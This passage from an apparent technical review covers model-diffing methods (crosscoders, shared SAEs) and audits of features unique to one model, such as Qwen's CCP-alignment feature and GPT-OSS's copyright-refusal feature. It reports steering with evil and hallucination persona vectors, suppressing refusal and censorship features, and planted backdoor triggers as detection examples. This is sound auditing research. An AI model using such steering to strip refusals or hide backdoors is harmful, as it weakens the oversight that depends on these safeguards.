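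These results don't show that models from four organizations differ in 24 features, because the encoders were trained throughout to agree and the text was ordinary English prose. Gemma's large share may reflect the unusual scale of its activations more than its concepts. In a test on synthetic data with 512 planted concepts, the shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs did. That test doesn't settle the matter either, because the concepts appear to have been common to all the synthetic models.

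A looser objective leaves more differences between models visible. Thasarathan and colleagues found USAE features that fired only for DinoV2, including several for lines converging toward a vanishing point and for tilted views. They consider these plausible because DinoV2's training rewards consistency across different views of an image. The features appeared even though, as they point out, universal training favors concepts that all the models represent well. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues reran USAE, about half of its features were active in only one or two of three encoders, compared with none in SPARC. They treat partial activity as a failure of alignment. Many of these features may be noise, but a real difference between encoders would also produce partial activity.

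The DFC has the opposite bias, because its reserved sections can fill up with concepts that both models have. Running both methods on the same pair of models would help identify features that only one model has. A feature in the DFC's reserved section is a better candidate if it has no counterpart in the shared dictionary.

The shared dictionary's reconstruction errors may also contain concepts worth examining. On average, dedicated SAEs explain 2.8 percentage points more of the variance than SharedSAE does. The backdoor trigger in the earlier example with models A and C made up only 0.3% of C's variance, so several such triggers could fit into that gap. A researcher could look for omitted concepts by training a small SAE on each model's reconstruction errors. Some would be ordinary shared concepts that the dictionary had no room for, so the researcher would still need to test each candidate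 separately in the other models.

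## Finding a feature that only one model has, and confirming it

The reserved sections of a DFC give a researcher thousands of candidate differences, most of them unimportant. Jiralerspong and Bricken sorted through such candidates twice, comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They recommend a "screen-and-verify" procedure, in which the researcher uses automatic labels to shorten the list and then tests the remaining features by steering. They found several features that clearly control what a model writes, but their evidence that the other model has no equivalent is much weaker.

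### Carrying persona vectors through the shared features

If the crosscoder had failed to align what the two models share, almost any feature could look exclusive to one model. The sycophancy test described earlier checks for this. It was one of three tests that each transferred a persona vector (a steering direction for a character trait) from Llama to Qwen. The other two vectors were for evil and hallucination.

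With $S$ for the ten shared features closest to the persona vector $v^A$, and $w_i=\cos(d_i^A,v^A)$ for their weights, the translated vector is

$$v^B=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_{i\in S}w_i}.$$

Jiralerspong and Bricken then rescale $v^B$ to the length of $v^A$.

For sycophancy, the ten weights add up to 2.44. The closest feature, which responds to emotional first-person language from narcissistic characters, has a weight of 0.38, or 16% of the total. A feature for factual claims and technical information still gets 9%, so the translation is rough.

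It still worked, at least in the published examples, as did the other two. The evil vector made Llama's responses dark and nihilistic, and Qwen's manipulative and predatory. With the hallucination vector, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. The last result is puzzling because most of the ten features behind it concern style or layout, such as corporate language, numbered lists, and colons used as delimiters. Only the features for satirical news and creative writing are even loosely related to making things up. Perhaps the layout features have effects their labels don't describe, or Qwen would invent prize winners under many kinds of steering.

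Steering Qwen with the average of ten random shared features would help decide between these explanations, but Jiralerspong and Bricken report only example responses, without scores or this control. The examples make a complete failure of alignment unlikely, though they don't show that the crosscoder has aligned rare concepts, which matter most for the rest of the procedure.

### From 26,172 reserved features to eight

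The next step is to label the features. For each one, Claude Opus 4.1 reads the ten texts that activate it most, with the important tokens marked, and writes a short description. Claude then sees the description alongside 20 texts, ten that strongly activate the feature and ten random ones, and decides which texts match. A feature counts as interpretable if at least 80% of these decisions are correct. The test is lenient because the random texts will mostly be about something else, so even an overly broad description can pass.

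The labelling prompt also includes a question about whether the feature relates to potentially harmful content or behavior, such as censorship, deception, violence, hacking or medical misinformation. If Claude answers yes, the feature goes on a list for closer study. The table shows how many reserved features were left after each step.

| | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
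| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 | 26,172 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 | 24,144 |
| Also interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 | 20,093 |
| Also flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 | 1,063 |
| Presented as findings with clear steering | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Dead features make up 8% of the total, and uninterpretable ones another 15%. Nearly all the dead ones are in the Llama–Qwen comparison, where 15% of the reserved features are dead. In the whole dictionary, 5% are dead, which implies about 4% of the shared features. This suggests the reserved sections were larger than training could fill, at least for Llama.

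Flagging removes 95% of the interpretable features, by far the largest cut in absolute terms. Because the prompt covers only harm and not whether the two models are likely to differ, flagging can discard a harmless difference and keep a harmful topic on which the models are equally knowledgeable. Of the 351 flagged features in Llama, 141 concern sexual content and 96 concern violence. In Qwen, the largest groups are violence (60) and hacking (51).

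Many of these are probably false positives. In both comparisons, the two models' reserved sections contain similar features for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical topics, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that both models refused prompts with such content in similar ways, and they suggest that the models may produce the same safety behavior through different internal mechanisms. Alternatively, the DFC may have split one shared concept into two exclusive features, which the correlation check described earlier could reveal.

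The last step, from 1,063 features to eight, involved human judgment as well as steering. Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for features that could explain a meaningful difference in behavior, but they don't report how many they steered with. Four other features in the first comparison looked relevant but had no clear effect. They concerned the Falun Gong religious movement and the origins of COVID-19 in Qwen, and Native American history and conservative rhetoric about political opponents in Llama.

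Only about one reserved feature in 3,300 became a finding. The procedure never examined most of the others closely, so they aren't necessarily all spurious. Nobody has counted the false positives, so the method's precision is unknown. But Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features identified as exclusive don't capture meaningful behavioral differences, and they present the method as a first screen that needs verification.

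### What the features do when amplified or suppressed

A feature's label describes the text on which the feature fires, so it can mislead readers about the feature's effect. For example, amplifying Qwen's main political feature makes Qwen defend the Chinese government. The label suggests criticism of the government instead, because it mentions Chinese human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists.

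Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the models by adding $\alpha\, s_{\max} d_i$ to the activation at every token, where $s_{\max}$ is the feature's highest strength in the training data. Setting $\alpha=1$ therefore matches the strongest natural activation, and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature. They wrote 30 prompts to test each of the main features, and a second set of 30 for copyright refusal. Claude rated the behavior and the coherence of every answer from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to percentages, so the lowest possible rating of 1 becomes 20%.

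| Feature | Model | Amplified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | Qwen, DeepSeek | more propaganda | less censorship |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | claims of American superiority | no clear effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | copyright concerns about harmless requests | attempts to reproduce protected text |
| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS | mentions of ChatGPT, after coherence falls | not reported |

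The CCP feature has the best evidence. Its effect grows steadily with steering strength in both directions, and Qwen's answers remain coherent at the strengths that change its behavior. When asked about June 4, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, the unsteered model declines to answer. At a strength of −1.5, it describes the protests, the use of force and civilian deaths. At +2, it describes the government's actions as aimed at stability and national unity.

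The ratings measured only alignment and coherence for this feature, so they don't show that suppressing it makes Qwen more accurate. A less censored answer can still be false. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) removed a different direction from Qwen3-8B, the mean difference between prompts on topics sensitive to the CCP and matched controls. Refusals disappeared, but 39% of the answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The two interventions also differ in strength, and the published answers from the DFC comparison look better than Frank's.

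Three narrower features in Qwen concern Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending to developing countries. Amplifying them can bring politics into a neutral conversation. When asked "What's on your mind?" with the Taiwan feature at +3, Qwen ends up claiming to be the only legitimate government of China. Suppressing them has no interpretable effect.

The American exceptionalism feature can also make Llama express American exceptionalism. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, unsteered Llama names Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. Steered at +0.5, it puts the United States first in one field after another. But suppressing the feature changes little, and the unsteered answer is hardly exceptionalist. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can change Llama's answers, but doesn't show that Llama normally relies on it.

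Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether the political features were specific to one country. When they amplified Llama's feature, the model described the United States even when asked to describe China, India or Italy. Qwen brought up the Communist Party when asked about controversies in other countries. These results make it unlikely that the features represent national pride or propaganda in general. However, the Llama result could also come from a feature for the United States as a superpower, since amplifying it changed the topic of the responses as well as the opinions in them.

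The copyright refusal feature is the most interesting finding for auditing because nobody was looking for it. The researchers had expected the political features because of earlier work on censorship in a DeepSeek model. When they suppressed the copyright feature, GPT-OSS refused fewer requests for lyrics and passages from books, but its coherence fell sharply and most of the text was invented, including the lines it gave for Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Suppressing the feature therefore doesn't unlock memorized text. When they amplified it to +0.8, GPT-OSS considered in its reasoning whether an explanation of photosynthesis might be copyrighted, then gave one anyway. In another example, it refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

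The loss of coherence makes the copyright result harder to interpret, since a generally disrupted model may also refuse less often. To control for this, Frank removed directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction at six layers in each of five models. None of these removals changed the refusal rate by more than 8.3 percentage points. A similar control in GPT-OSS, with random directions that reduce coherence by the same amount, would show how much of the drop in refusals is specific to the copyright feature.

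The charts for these experiments also include the other model in each pair, where steering had almost no effect. Qwen, for instance, stayed at 20% for American exceptionalism. It isn't clear what this adds, because a feature in Llama's reserved section has no direction in Qwen, and Jiralerspong and Bricken don't specify which vector they added. If they used Qwen's decoder weights for the feature, those are zero by design, so steering couldn't have changed anything. If they mapped Llama's direction into Qwen, the result largely repeats the exclusivity test.

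### How the exclusivity score works

The exclusivity score is meant to test a feature without relying on the crosscoder that found it. It has six steps:

1. Train affine maps in both directions between the models on a separate set of paired activations, using the stitching method of Chen and colleagues.
2. Map the feature's decoder direction from its own model, the source, into the other model, the target.
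3. Steer the source with the original direction and the target with the mapped one. Use three open prompts ("What's on your mind?", "What do you want to talk about?" and "Tell me something") and strengths from 0 to 10.
4. Have Claude rate from 1 to 5 how interpretable the effect is in the source, and drop features that score below 3.
5. Have Claude rate from 1 to 5 how similar the effects are in the two models, looking only at the topic or behavior that the steering induces. Claude is told to ignore gibberish and the strength at which an effect begins.
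6. Subtract the similarity rating from 6.

A feature with the same effect in both models scores 1, and one with completely different effects scores 5. The researchers checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand. All the political features in the first comparison scored 5, as did the CCP, copyright and ChatGPT features in the second.

They also used the score to compare the DFC with a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, sampling 500 features from each model's exclusive set and 500 shared ones. The DFC's exclusive features more often scored 5, while the standard crosscoder's were split between high and low scores. The distributions for shared features were almost identical. This is reasonable evidence that the DFC's exclusive features transfer less well, but features can transfer poorly for several reasons.

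The filter in step 4 applies only to the source. If the mapped direction produces nothing interpretable in the target, the two effects are completely different and the feature scores 5. The score therefore can't distinguish a feature with no counterpart from one that the affine map failed to carry over. Semantic features often transfer badly even within one model family, so the map probably fails often.

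### How "floating islands" got the top score

Jiralerspong and Bricken illustrate the top score with a Llama feature for floating islands. At a strength of 5, Llama describes itself as a floating island resort with floating houses and a floating restaurant. At the same strength, Qwen repeats "the user is the user". Claude rated the effects as completely different, and the feature scored 5.

Qwen probably has some representation of floating islands, but the mapped direction probably doesn't correspond to any concept in Qwen, and adding a large multiple of it disrupts the model. The strengths are very high. If they follow the scaling described above, a strength of 5 is five times the strongest natural activation. At a strength of 3, Llama's own answer was still about being a language model.

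The other published examples support this explanation. Qwen also starts repeating phrases about "the user" when steered with two unrelated Llama features, one for question-and-answer dialogue and one for legal time limits and problems. The second feature got the lowest exclusivity score because Qwen also repeatedly mentioned problems. When unrelated directions cause similar repetition in a model, we can learn little about any of the concepts from that repetition.

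An error in the mapping may be part of the cause. The formula for the score maps a direction as $d'=Wd+b$, which includes the offset $b$. But the offset cancels for a steering direction, as shown earlier, and Chen and colleagues leave it out when they move feature vectors.

In the earlier example with models A and C, suppose every activation in C also contains a constant $(0,0,5)$. The correct steering vectors in C for French and question are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, with a cosine of 0.71. Adding the offset changes them to $(1,0,5)$ and $(1,1,5)$, with a cosine of 0.98. Both then point mostly along C's third direction, which is unrelated to either concept. If the offset is large in the real map and the code follows the formula, many features would have similar and meaningless effects in the target model.

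This would be easy to check by recomputing the scores without $b$ and by steering Qwen with $b$ alone. If steering with $b$ alone produces text about "the user", the offset is at least partly responsible for the top scores.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also list twelve randomly chosen exclusive features with a score of 5, six from each model. Llama's include features for hiking trails, severe winter weather and travel advice. Qwen's include features for leap years, installing software on Linux, the phrase "building materials", and dowries. Both models can surely write about all of these. The political features also have a score of 5, so the score alone is not a reason to consider them more exclusive than the feature for hiking trails.

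A useful control would calculate the score for features that almost certainly have a counterpart, such as those for specific countries or programming languages, and that fire about as often as the political ones. If half of them score 5, a score of 5 for CCP alignment is weak evidence that only one model has that feature. The shared features from the DFC comparison could provide a rough baseline, but they would need to be matched for frequency because affine maps handle rare concepts worst.

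### Repeating the training

Because dictionaries depend on their random starting points, a finding from one run may not recur in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs and one standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen. Three of the DFCs reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random seeds. The other two reserved 1% and 3%.

| Feature | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 | Standard |
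|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| American exceptionalism | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Chinese lending | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hong Kong | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Taiwan | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The CCP alignment feature appeared in all five DFC runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, the counts Anthropic gives in its summary of the work. The paper also gives 2 of 3 for American exceptionalism, which counts only the three runs with 5% partitions. That figure is the better measure of how much the result depends on the seed, because the full set of five runs also varies the partition size.

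Five runs are too few for a precise estimate. If every run had the same chance of finding a feature, five successes out of five would still be fairly compatible with a true rate of 55%, and four out of five with one of about 35%. (At those rates, a result at least this good would occur by luck one time in twenty.)

The counts also depend on what qualifies as the same feature. In the second 5% run, the feature counted as CCP alignment has a label about authoritarian governments and censorship, particularly under communist regimes. In the 3% run, the feature counted as American exceptionalism has a label about persuasive political language and strong claims about American politics and achievements. These features may well have similar effects, but matching labels are weaker evidence than steering with each run's feature.

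The narrower features are much less stable. The Falun Gong, COVID-19, Native American and conservative-opposition features appeared only in the first 5% run, and a feature for the South China Sea only in the second. If a feature has a one-in-three chance of appearing in each run, three independent runs would all miss it about 30% of the time. An auditor who trains only one DFC is therefore likely to miss many specific differences. Training takes about a day on a single H100 GPU once the activations are stored, so several runs are practical. Labelling is a bigger burden, at about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment.

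The published repetitions cover only Llama and Qwen. The copyright refusal feature, the one real surprise, comes from a single run. The CCP alignment feature reappeared in the second comparison, which used a different partner model, but DeepSeek's model is a further-trained Qwen3-8B, so this isn't an independent replication.

The standard crosscoder also found a version of the CCP feature, along with a Llama feature for American political discourse. They ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that examining only the top 1,310 features, the size of the 1% partition, would have missed both. This is a fair argument for the 1% DFC, which found both of its main political features within that many candidates. An auditor using the 5% DFC has to screen about 6,550 features per model, and screening that many in the standard crosscoder would have uncovered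 both features too. The 5% DFC's advantage is that it also found the narrower features.

### A missing direction or a missing concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen's direction for CCP alignment has "no direct linear analogue in Llama's activation space" and that it affects Qwen's behavior. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the feature is absent in the American models.

Steering changes Qwen's answers consistently across prompts, which supports the second half of their claim well, but they haven't established the first half, that the feature is exclusive to Qwen. Its place in the reserved section isn't evidence, since the design makes every feature there exclusive to one model. The exclusivity score shows only that one affine map, fitted to general text, didn't produce a direction with the same effect. The researchers also found no feature for Chinese government alignment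 in Llama's reserved section, but a counterpart could be among the 117,964 shared features. They acknowledge this possibility for the general safety features.

Steering is also limited because its effect depends on the layers after the direction as well as on the direction itself. Suppose both models have a direction for "this topic is sensitive in China", but only Qwen's later layers respond to it with refusals or propaganda. A perfect map would carry Qwen's direction to Llama's equivalent, but steering Llama with it would still not produce propaganda. The feature would score 5 even though both models represent the concept linearly and the map worked.

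Frank's results make this a realistic possibility. Frank trained probes on 24 prompts about topics sensitive to the CCP and 24 matched controls. The probes' perfect accuracy on the training prompts was uninformative, because probes could also learn randomly shuffled labels perfectly. A better test was to train probes on five topics and have them classify prompts about a sixth. At the best layer, accuracy on the left-out topics averaged 97.9% in Qwen3-8B, 93.8% in DeepSeek-R1-7B and 99.0% in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

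A Western model can therefore recognize the category as well as Qwen does. The Chinese models differ from it mainly in how they respond once they recognize it. In Chinese, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 4.83 on a five-point scale of pro-government framing, while Phi's averaged 1.83. Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, could also recognize the topics but never refused the English prompts. Frank concludes that detecting a concept is separate from acting on it, and that training after pretraining mainly changes how a model acts.

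The probe tests used only 48 prompts, and Phi's average fell to 83.3% over a range of middle and later layers chosen in advance. Frank didn't run this test on Llama-3.1-8B. Recognizing a sensitive topic also differs from representing the government's position on it. But Qwen's exclusive feature fires on text about dissent and human rights in China, which is close to what the probes detect, so Llama quite possibly has a linear representation of those topics.

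Two experiments could test the claim that Llama has no linear analogue of Qwen's feature more directly. One is to apply the prediction test from the section on linear maps to many texts about Chinese politics. If Llama's activations accurately predict the strength of Qwen's feature, the claim is wrong about what the feature detects. The other is to look for a direction in Llama with the same effect. A researcher could take the difference between Llama's mean activations on Chinese state media and on independent reporting about the same events, then steer Llama with it. If Llama starts to defend the government's positions, it has a direction for this behavior that the affine map didn't find.

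## Deciding whether architecture caused the difference

Even if better tests confirmed that Qwen3-8B has the CCP alignment feature and Llama-3.1-8B doesn't, we wouldn't know why. Alibaba and Meta trained their models on different text, with different tokenizers and different post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), and the networks differ in depth. Any of these differences, or chance, could have produced the feature. Most pairs of released models have this problem. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), a study of Mamba models, warns that its comparisons don't isolate architecture, because the models also differ in training data, size, tokenizer, numerical precision and competence.

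### A design that separates the causes

To separate the causes, researchers usually have to train models themselves. The smallest complete design crosses two architectures (1 and 2) with two sets of training data (X and Y) and trains each combination from two random seeds, which makes eight models. Let $y_{1X}$ be some measurement of a feature, such as the strength of its steering effect, averaged over the two seeds of architecture 1 trained on data X. The effects of architecture and data are

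$$E_{\text{arch}}=\tfrac12\big[(y_{1X}-y_{2X})+(y_{1Y}-y_{2Y})\big],\qquad E_{\text{data}}=\tfrac12\big[(y_{1X}-y_{1Y})+(y_{2X}-y_{2Y})\big].$$

Each difference in the first formula holds the data fixed and varies the architecture, and each difference in the second holds the architecture fixed and varies the data. The variation between seeds shows how large an effect has to be to stand out from noise. If two runs of the same architecture on the same data typically differ by 0.3, an architecture effect of 0.1 is probably noise. The two differences within a formula can also be inconsistent, for example if an architecture develops the feature only when the data contain a lot of Chinese text. In that case the average is misleading, because the effect comes from the combination of architecture and data.

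Varying post-training and model size too would double the number of models again for each factor, so in practice researchers vary one factor and try to hold the rest fixed.

Counts of exclusive features also need a baseline. *ChronoLens* (2026) uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time. It trains a second "null" crosscoder on data pooled from all periods, so any period-specific features in that crosscoder must be spurious. It accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many period-specific features as the null one. For architectures, the closest equivalent is a crosscoder trained on two models with the same architecture but different random seeds.

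### A transformer and a state-space model with the same training data

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) carried out the half of this design that varies architecture. It compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba. Both models were trained on the Pile, a public text dataset, and share a tokenizer and a width of 768. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature, from any layer, that correlated with it most.

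They repeated the search twice, once with a second Pythia trained with a different seed and data order, and once with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

| Where the match came from | Mean highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the gap between 0.74 and 1 appears in the baselines, where the architecture stays the same. Changing only the SAEs produces a gap of 0.19, and retraining the transformer adds another 0.05. That leaves only 0.02 for the change to Mamba, which is probably a slight underestimate because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates for each match.

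The average also depends heavily on simple features. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and most features with correlations near 1 respond to a single token, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. To correct for complexity, Wang and colleagues subtracted each feature's correlation with its match in the second Pythia from its correlation with its match in Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of the features, and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. Mamba may lack a feature with a difference of −0.22, but we would need a third Pythia to know how often two transformers differ that much by chance.

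Repeating the comparison with RWKV, a recurrent model, gave nearly the same results. The correlations were slightly lower, which may be due to the SAE training. Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth in Pythia and Mamba, which supports the usual practice of pairing layers by relative depth.

Wang and colleagues also compared the circuit, or group of components, that performs induction, in which a model that has read "A B" predicts B when it meets A again. Transformers do this with two attention heads. The first attaches information about each token to the next token, and the second uses that information to find B. Mamba has no attention heads. The researchers altered the first part of the text, passed the change through one component at a time, and measured how far B's score fell. Altering Mamba's running state at layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, and no other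 layer lowered it by much more than 2. A short convolution in that layer combines A and B and writes them into the state one token after B. The algorithm is much the same as in a transformer, but the one-token delay is a difference in mechanism that the feature correlations don't show.

Later comparisons have weaker controls. Gabriel and colleagues compared five architectures and found that Mamba agreed least with the other four models, but the models also differ in training data. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with features of Pythia-70M. It counts two features as aligned if the Jaccard overlap between the tokens they fire on is above 0.35.

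That threshold is far too low to support the conclusion. The best match for every Mamba feature scored between 0.23 and 0.41, so even the best pair disagreed on more than half of the tokens where either feature fired. Two unrelated features that each fire on 52% of all tokens would reach 0.35 by chance. SAE features should be much sparser than that, but the Mamba SAE may have very dense ones, since matching single-token features should score far above 0.41. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no chance baseline and that Pythia's dictionary was almost three times as large as Mamba's.

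One comparison has already been corrected because its dictionaries differed in size. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) originally reported 283 selective features in a Mamba model and 170 in a transformer. With equal dictionaries of 1,024 features, the counts are 115 and 20. The paper withdraws the earlier figures and no longer treats the difference as evidence that one architecture is superior.

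### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many MLP blocks in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them, while a dense model has one block per layer and sends every token through it. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares a small model of each kind. Both have five layers and the same number of active parameters, and both were trained for two passes over about a billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and simple English stories. The researchers trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the output of the third layer, and it explained about 87% of the variance.

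| | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense only | 3,226 | 14% |
| MoE only | 910 | 4% |

The MoE-only features fired more often than the shared ones, and the dense-only features fired less often. The researchers conclude that the MoE has fewer but more specialized features. However, a specialized feature should fire rarely, so the firing rates seem to be evidence against specialization. The researchers also didn't examine what any of the features respond to.

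The counts are also hard to interpret. The study uses the same measure of exclusivity as Minder and colleagues, with cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7, so a feature counts as dense-only even if its direction in the MoE is 60% as long as in the dense model. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the activations, so longer activations in the dense model could account for some of the imbalance.

Designated shared features are another problem because, as explained earlier, they don't suit separately trained networks. This may be why the usual low penalty for these features led to poor reconstructions, and why the researchers had to raise it to about 0.7 times the normal one. They had adopted the method because a standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. But a near-zero cosine is normal even for a perfectly shared concept when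 the two models' coordinates are unrelated.

Holding the data fixed makes this a better test of architecture than most, but the study has only one model of each kind. Two dense models trained with different seeds might also show 3,226 exclusive features on one side and 910 on the other. Training a few more models of this size would take little compute.

### Hybrid and diffusion models

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger matched pair. It takes the design of Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and replaces three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The training data and settings are almost the same. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion and 30 heads per layer instead of 32, along with a few other small differences. The later training stages differ more,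 including in batch size and in how the model encodes position, so the models are most comparable at the end of pretraining.

The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer training tokens, so after equal training it is the better model. A feature found only in the hybrid might therefore be one that Olmo 3 would have learned with more training. Comparing the models at equal loss would test this, although they would then have been trained on different amounts of text.

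Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, measured where the hybrid predicts better than the transformer. Its advantage was 0.038 nats on content words such as nouns and verbs, 0.024 on function words, and almost none on repeated phrases. In synthetic tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which attribute belonged to which entity, and the transformer was better at closing brackets. These differences in loss suggest where to look for differences in features, but don't establish that they exist. If architecture creates exclusive features in this pair, good candidates are features that track entities in the hybrid and features for copying and matching brackets in the transformer.

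The hybrid Qwen3.5-2B, which fit well into SharedSAE's dictionary, is less useful here because it has no matched transformer in that experiment.

In diffusion language models, the training objective is another possible cause. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how much activations change from one layer to the next in three models. LLaDA is a diffusion model trained from scratch, Qwen2.5 writes from left to right, and Dream-7B started from Qwen2.5's weights and then had diffusion training. In LLaDA's first 13 layers, the cosine similarity between neighboring layers' activations stayed above 0.95. Qwen2.5 and Dream had no such plateau, and Dream's pattern closely followed Qwen2.5's.

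Dream's starting weights therefore seem to have mattered more than its new objective, at least on this measure. A model's ancestry is another possible cause, and it is easy to overlook when two developers release models under different names. Goel and colleagues plausibly attribute LLaDA's plateau to diffusion training, but LLaDA and Qwen2.5 come from different developers and differ in more than the objective. The researchers also know of no other diffusion model of this size trained from scratch.

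*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the same text for two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and two autoregressive models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In early layers, replacing a diffusion model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowered the model's loss, an effect that was weak or absent in the autoregressive models. Steering also tended to work better in the deep layers of the diffusion models, perhaps partly because it acts again at each of 30 denoising steps. Dream and Qwen2.5 are the best pair for finding features that the training objective created, because they share their starting weights and probably much of their coordinate system.

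### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These studies suggest that architecture has a fairly small effect on features when the data are the same. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes that neural networks with different architectures, objectives and even kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. It argues that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. If this is right, differences due to architecture should shrink as models improve.

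Huh and colleagues define a representation by the similarities between its activations for different inputs. If $f(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, the similarity of two inputs is the inner product $\langle f(x),f(x')\rangle$, and two models are aligned if they give similar inner products for the same pairs. In practice, they measured alignment by the share of nearest neighbors that two models have in common, much as Wolfram and Schein did for layers. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more aligned with one another. Using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, they also found that better language models were more aligned with vision models.

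*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 examples are too few for this test. In a pool that small, two models may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. When the pool grew to 15 million, the share of the ten nearest neighbors that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The share stayed stable only when the number of neighbors compared grew with the pool, which tests agreement on broad categories. The paper also reports that recent language models don't continue the original trend on reasoning benchmarks, although the trend partly holds on two tests of language modeling and common sense.

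Newer work leaves the dispute open. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer language models if the captions are informative enough. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a different training objective reached the same alignment with vision as next-token prediction while using 42 times fewer samples. This suggests that something matters besides scale.

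The critique matters less for comparisons between language models. In the larger pools, models of the same kind still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbors. Six language models from different families also ranked the similarity of image descriptions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

But even strong agreement of this kind is weak evidence about individual features, since two models can have perfectly matching features and different nearest neighbors. Suppose models A and B both have a feature for French and a feature for cooking, at right angles. A stores French with length 3 and cooking with length 1, and B does the reverse. Suppose we then compare a French text about cooking with a French text about football and an English text about cooking. In A, the activations of the three texts are $(3,1)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the football text is nearer to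 the first text. In B, they are $(1,3)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$, so the English text is nearer.

The reverse can happen too, as in the earlier CKA example with the backdoor trigger. If B is a copy of A with a backdoor added, and one of 1,024 texts contains the trigger, that text may lose all ten of its neighbors and drop out of about ten other texts' neighbor lists. The average agreement would still be about 0.998.

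If the inner product between the activations for every pair of inputs were exactly the same in two models, their activations would differ only by a rotation or reflection, and every direction in one would have a counterpart in the other. Real models are far from meeting this condition. Even if they met it, two SAEs could still learn different dictionaries, as they do when trained on the same model.

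### What could explain a political feature

For Qwen's CCP alignment feature, several explanations remain open, and more than one may be partly right.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it | Result if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in training | The same model trained from several seeds | The feature appears in only some runs |
| Pretraining text | The same architecture, pretrained with and without pro-government Chinese text | It appears only with that text |
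| Post-training | Qwen3-8B before and after post-training | It appears, or affects answers, only afterward |
| Architecture | Two architectures with the same data and post-training | It appears in only one, whatever the seed |

Architecture is the least likely of these causes. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are both dense transformers with a width of 4,096, and Qwen3-8B's four extra layers seem unlikely to explain why it defends the Chinese government. Frank's results suggest that post-training is the more likely cause.

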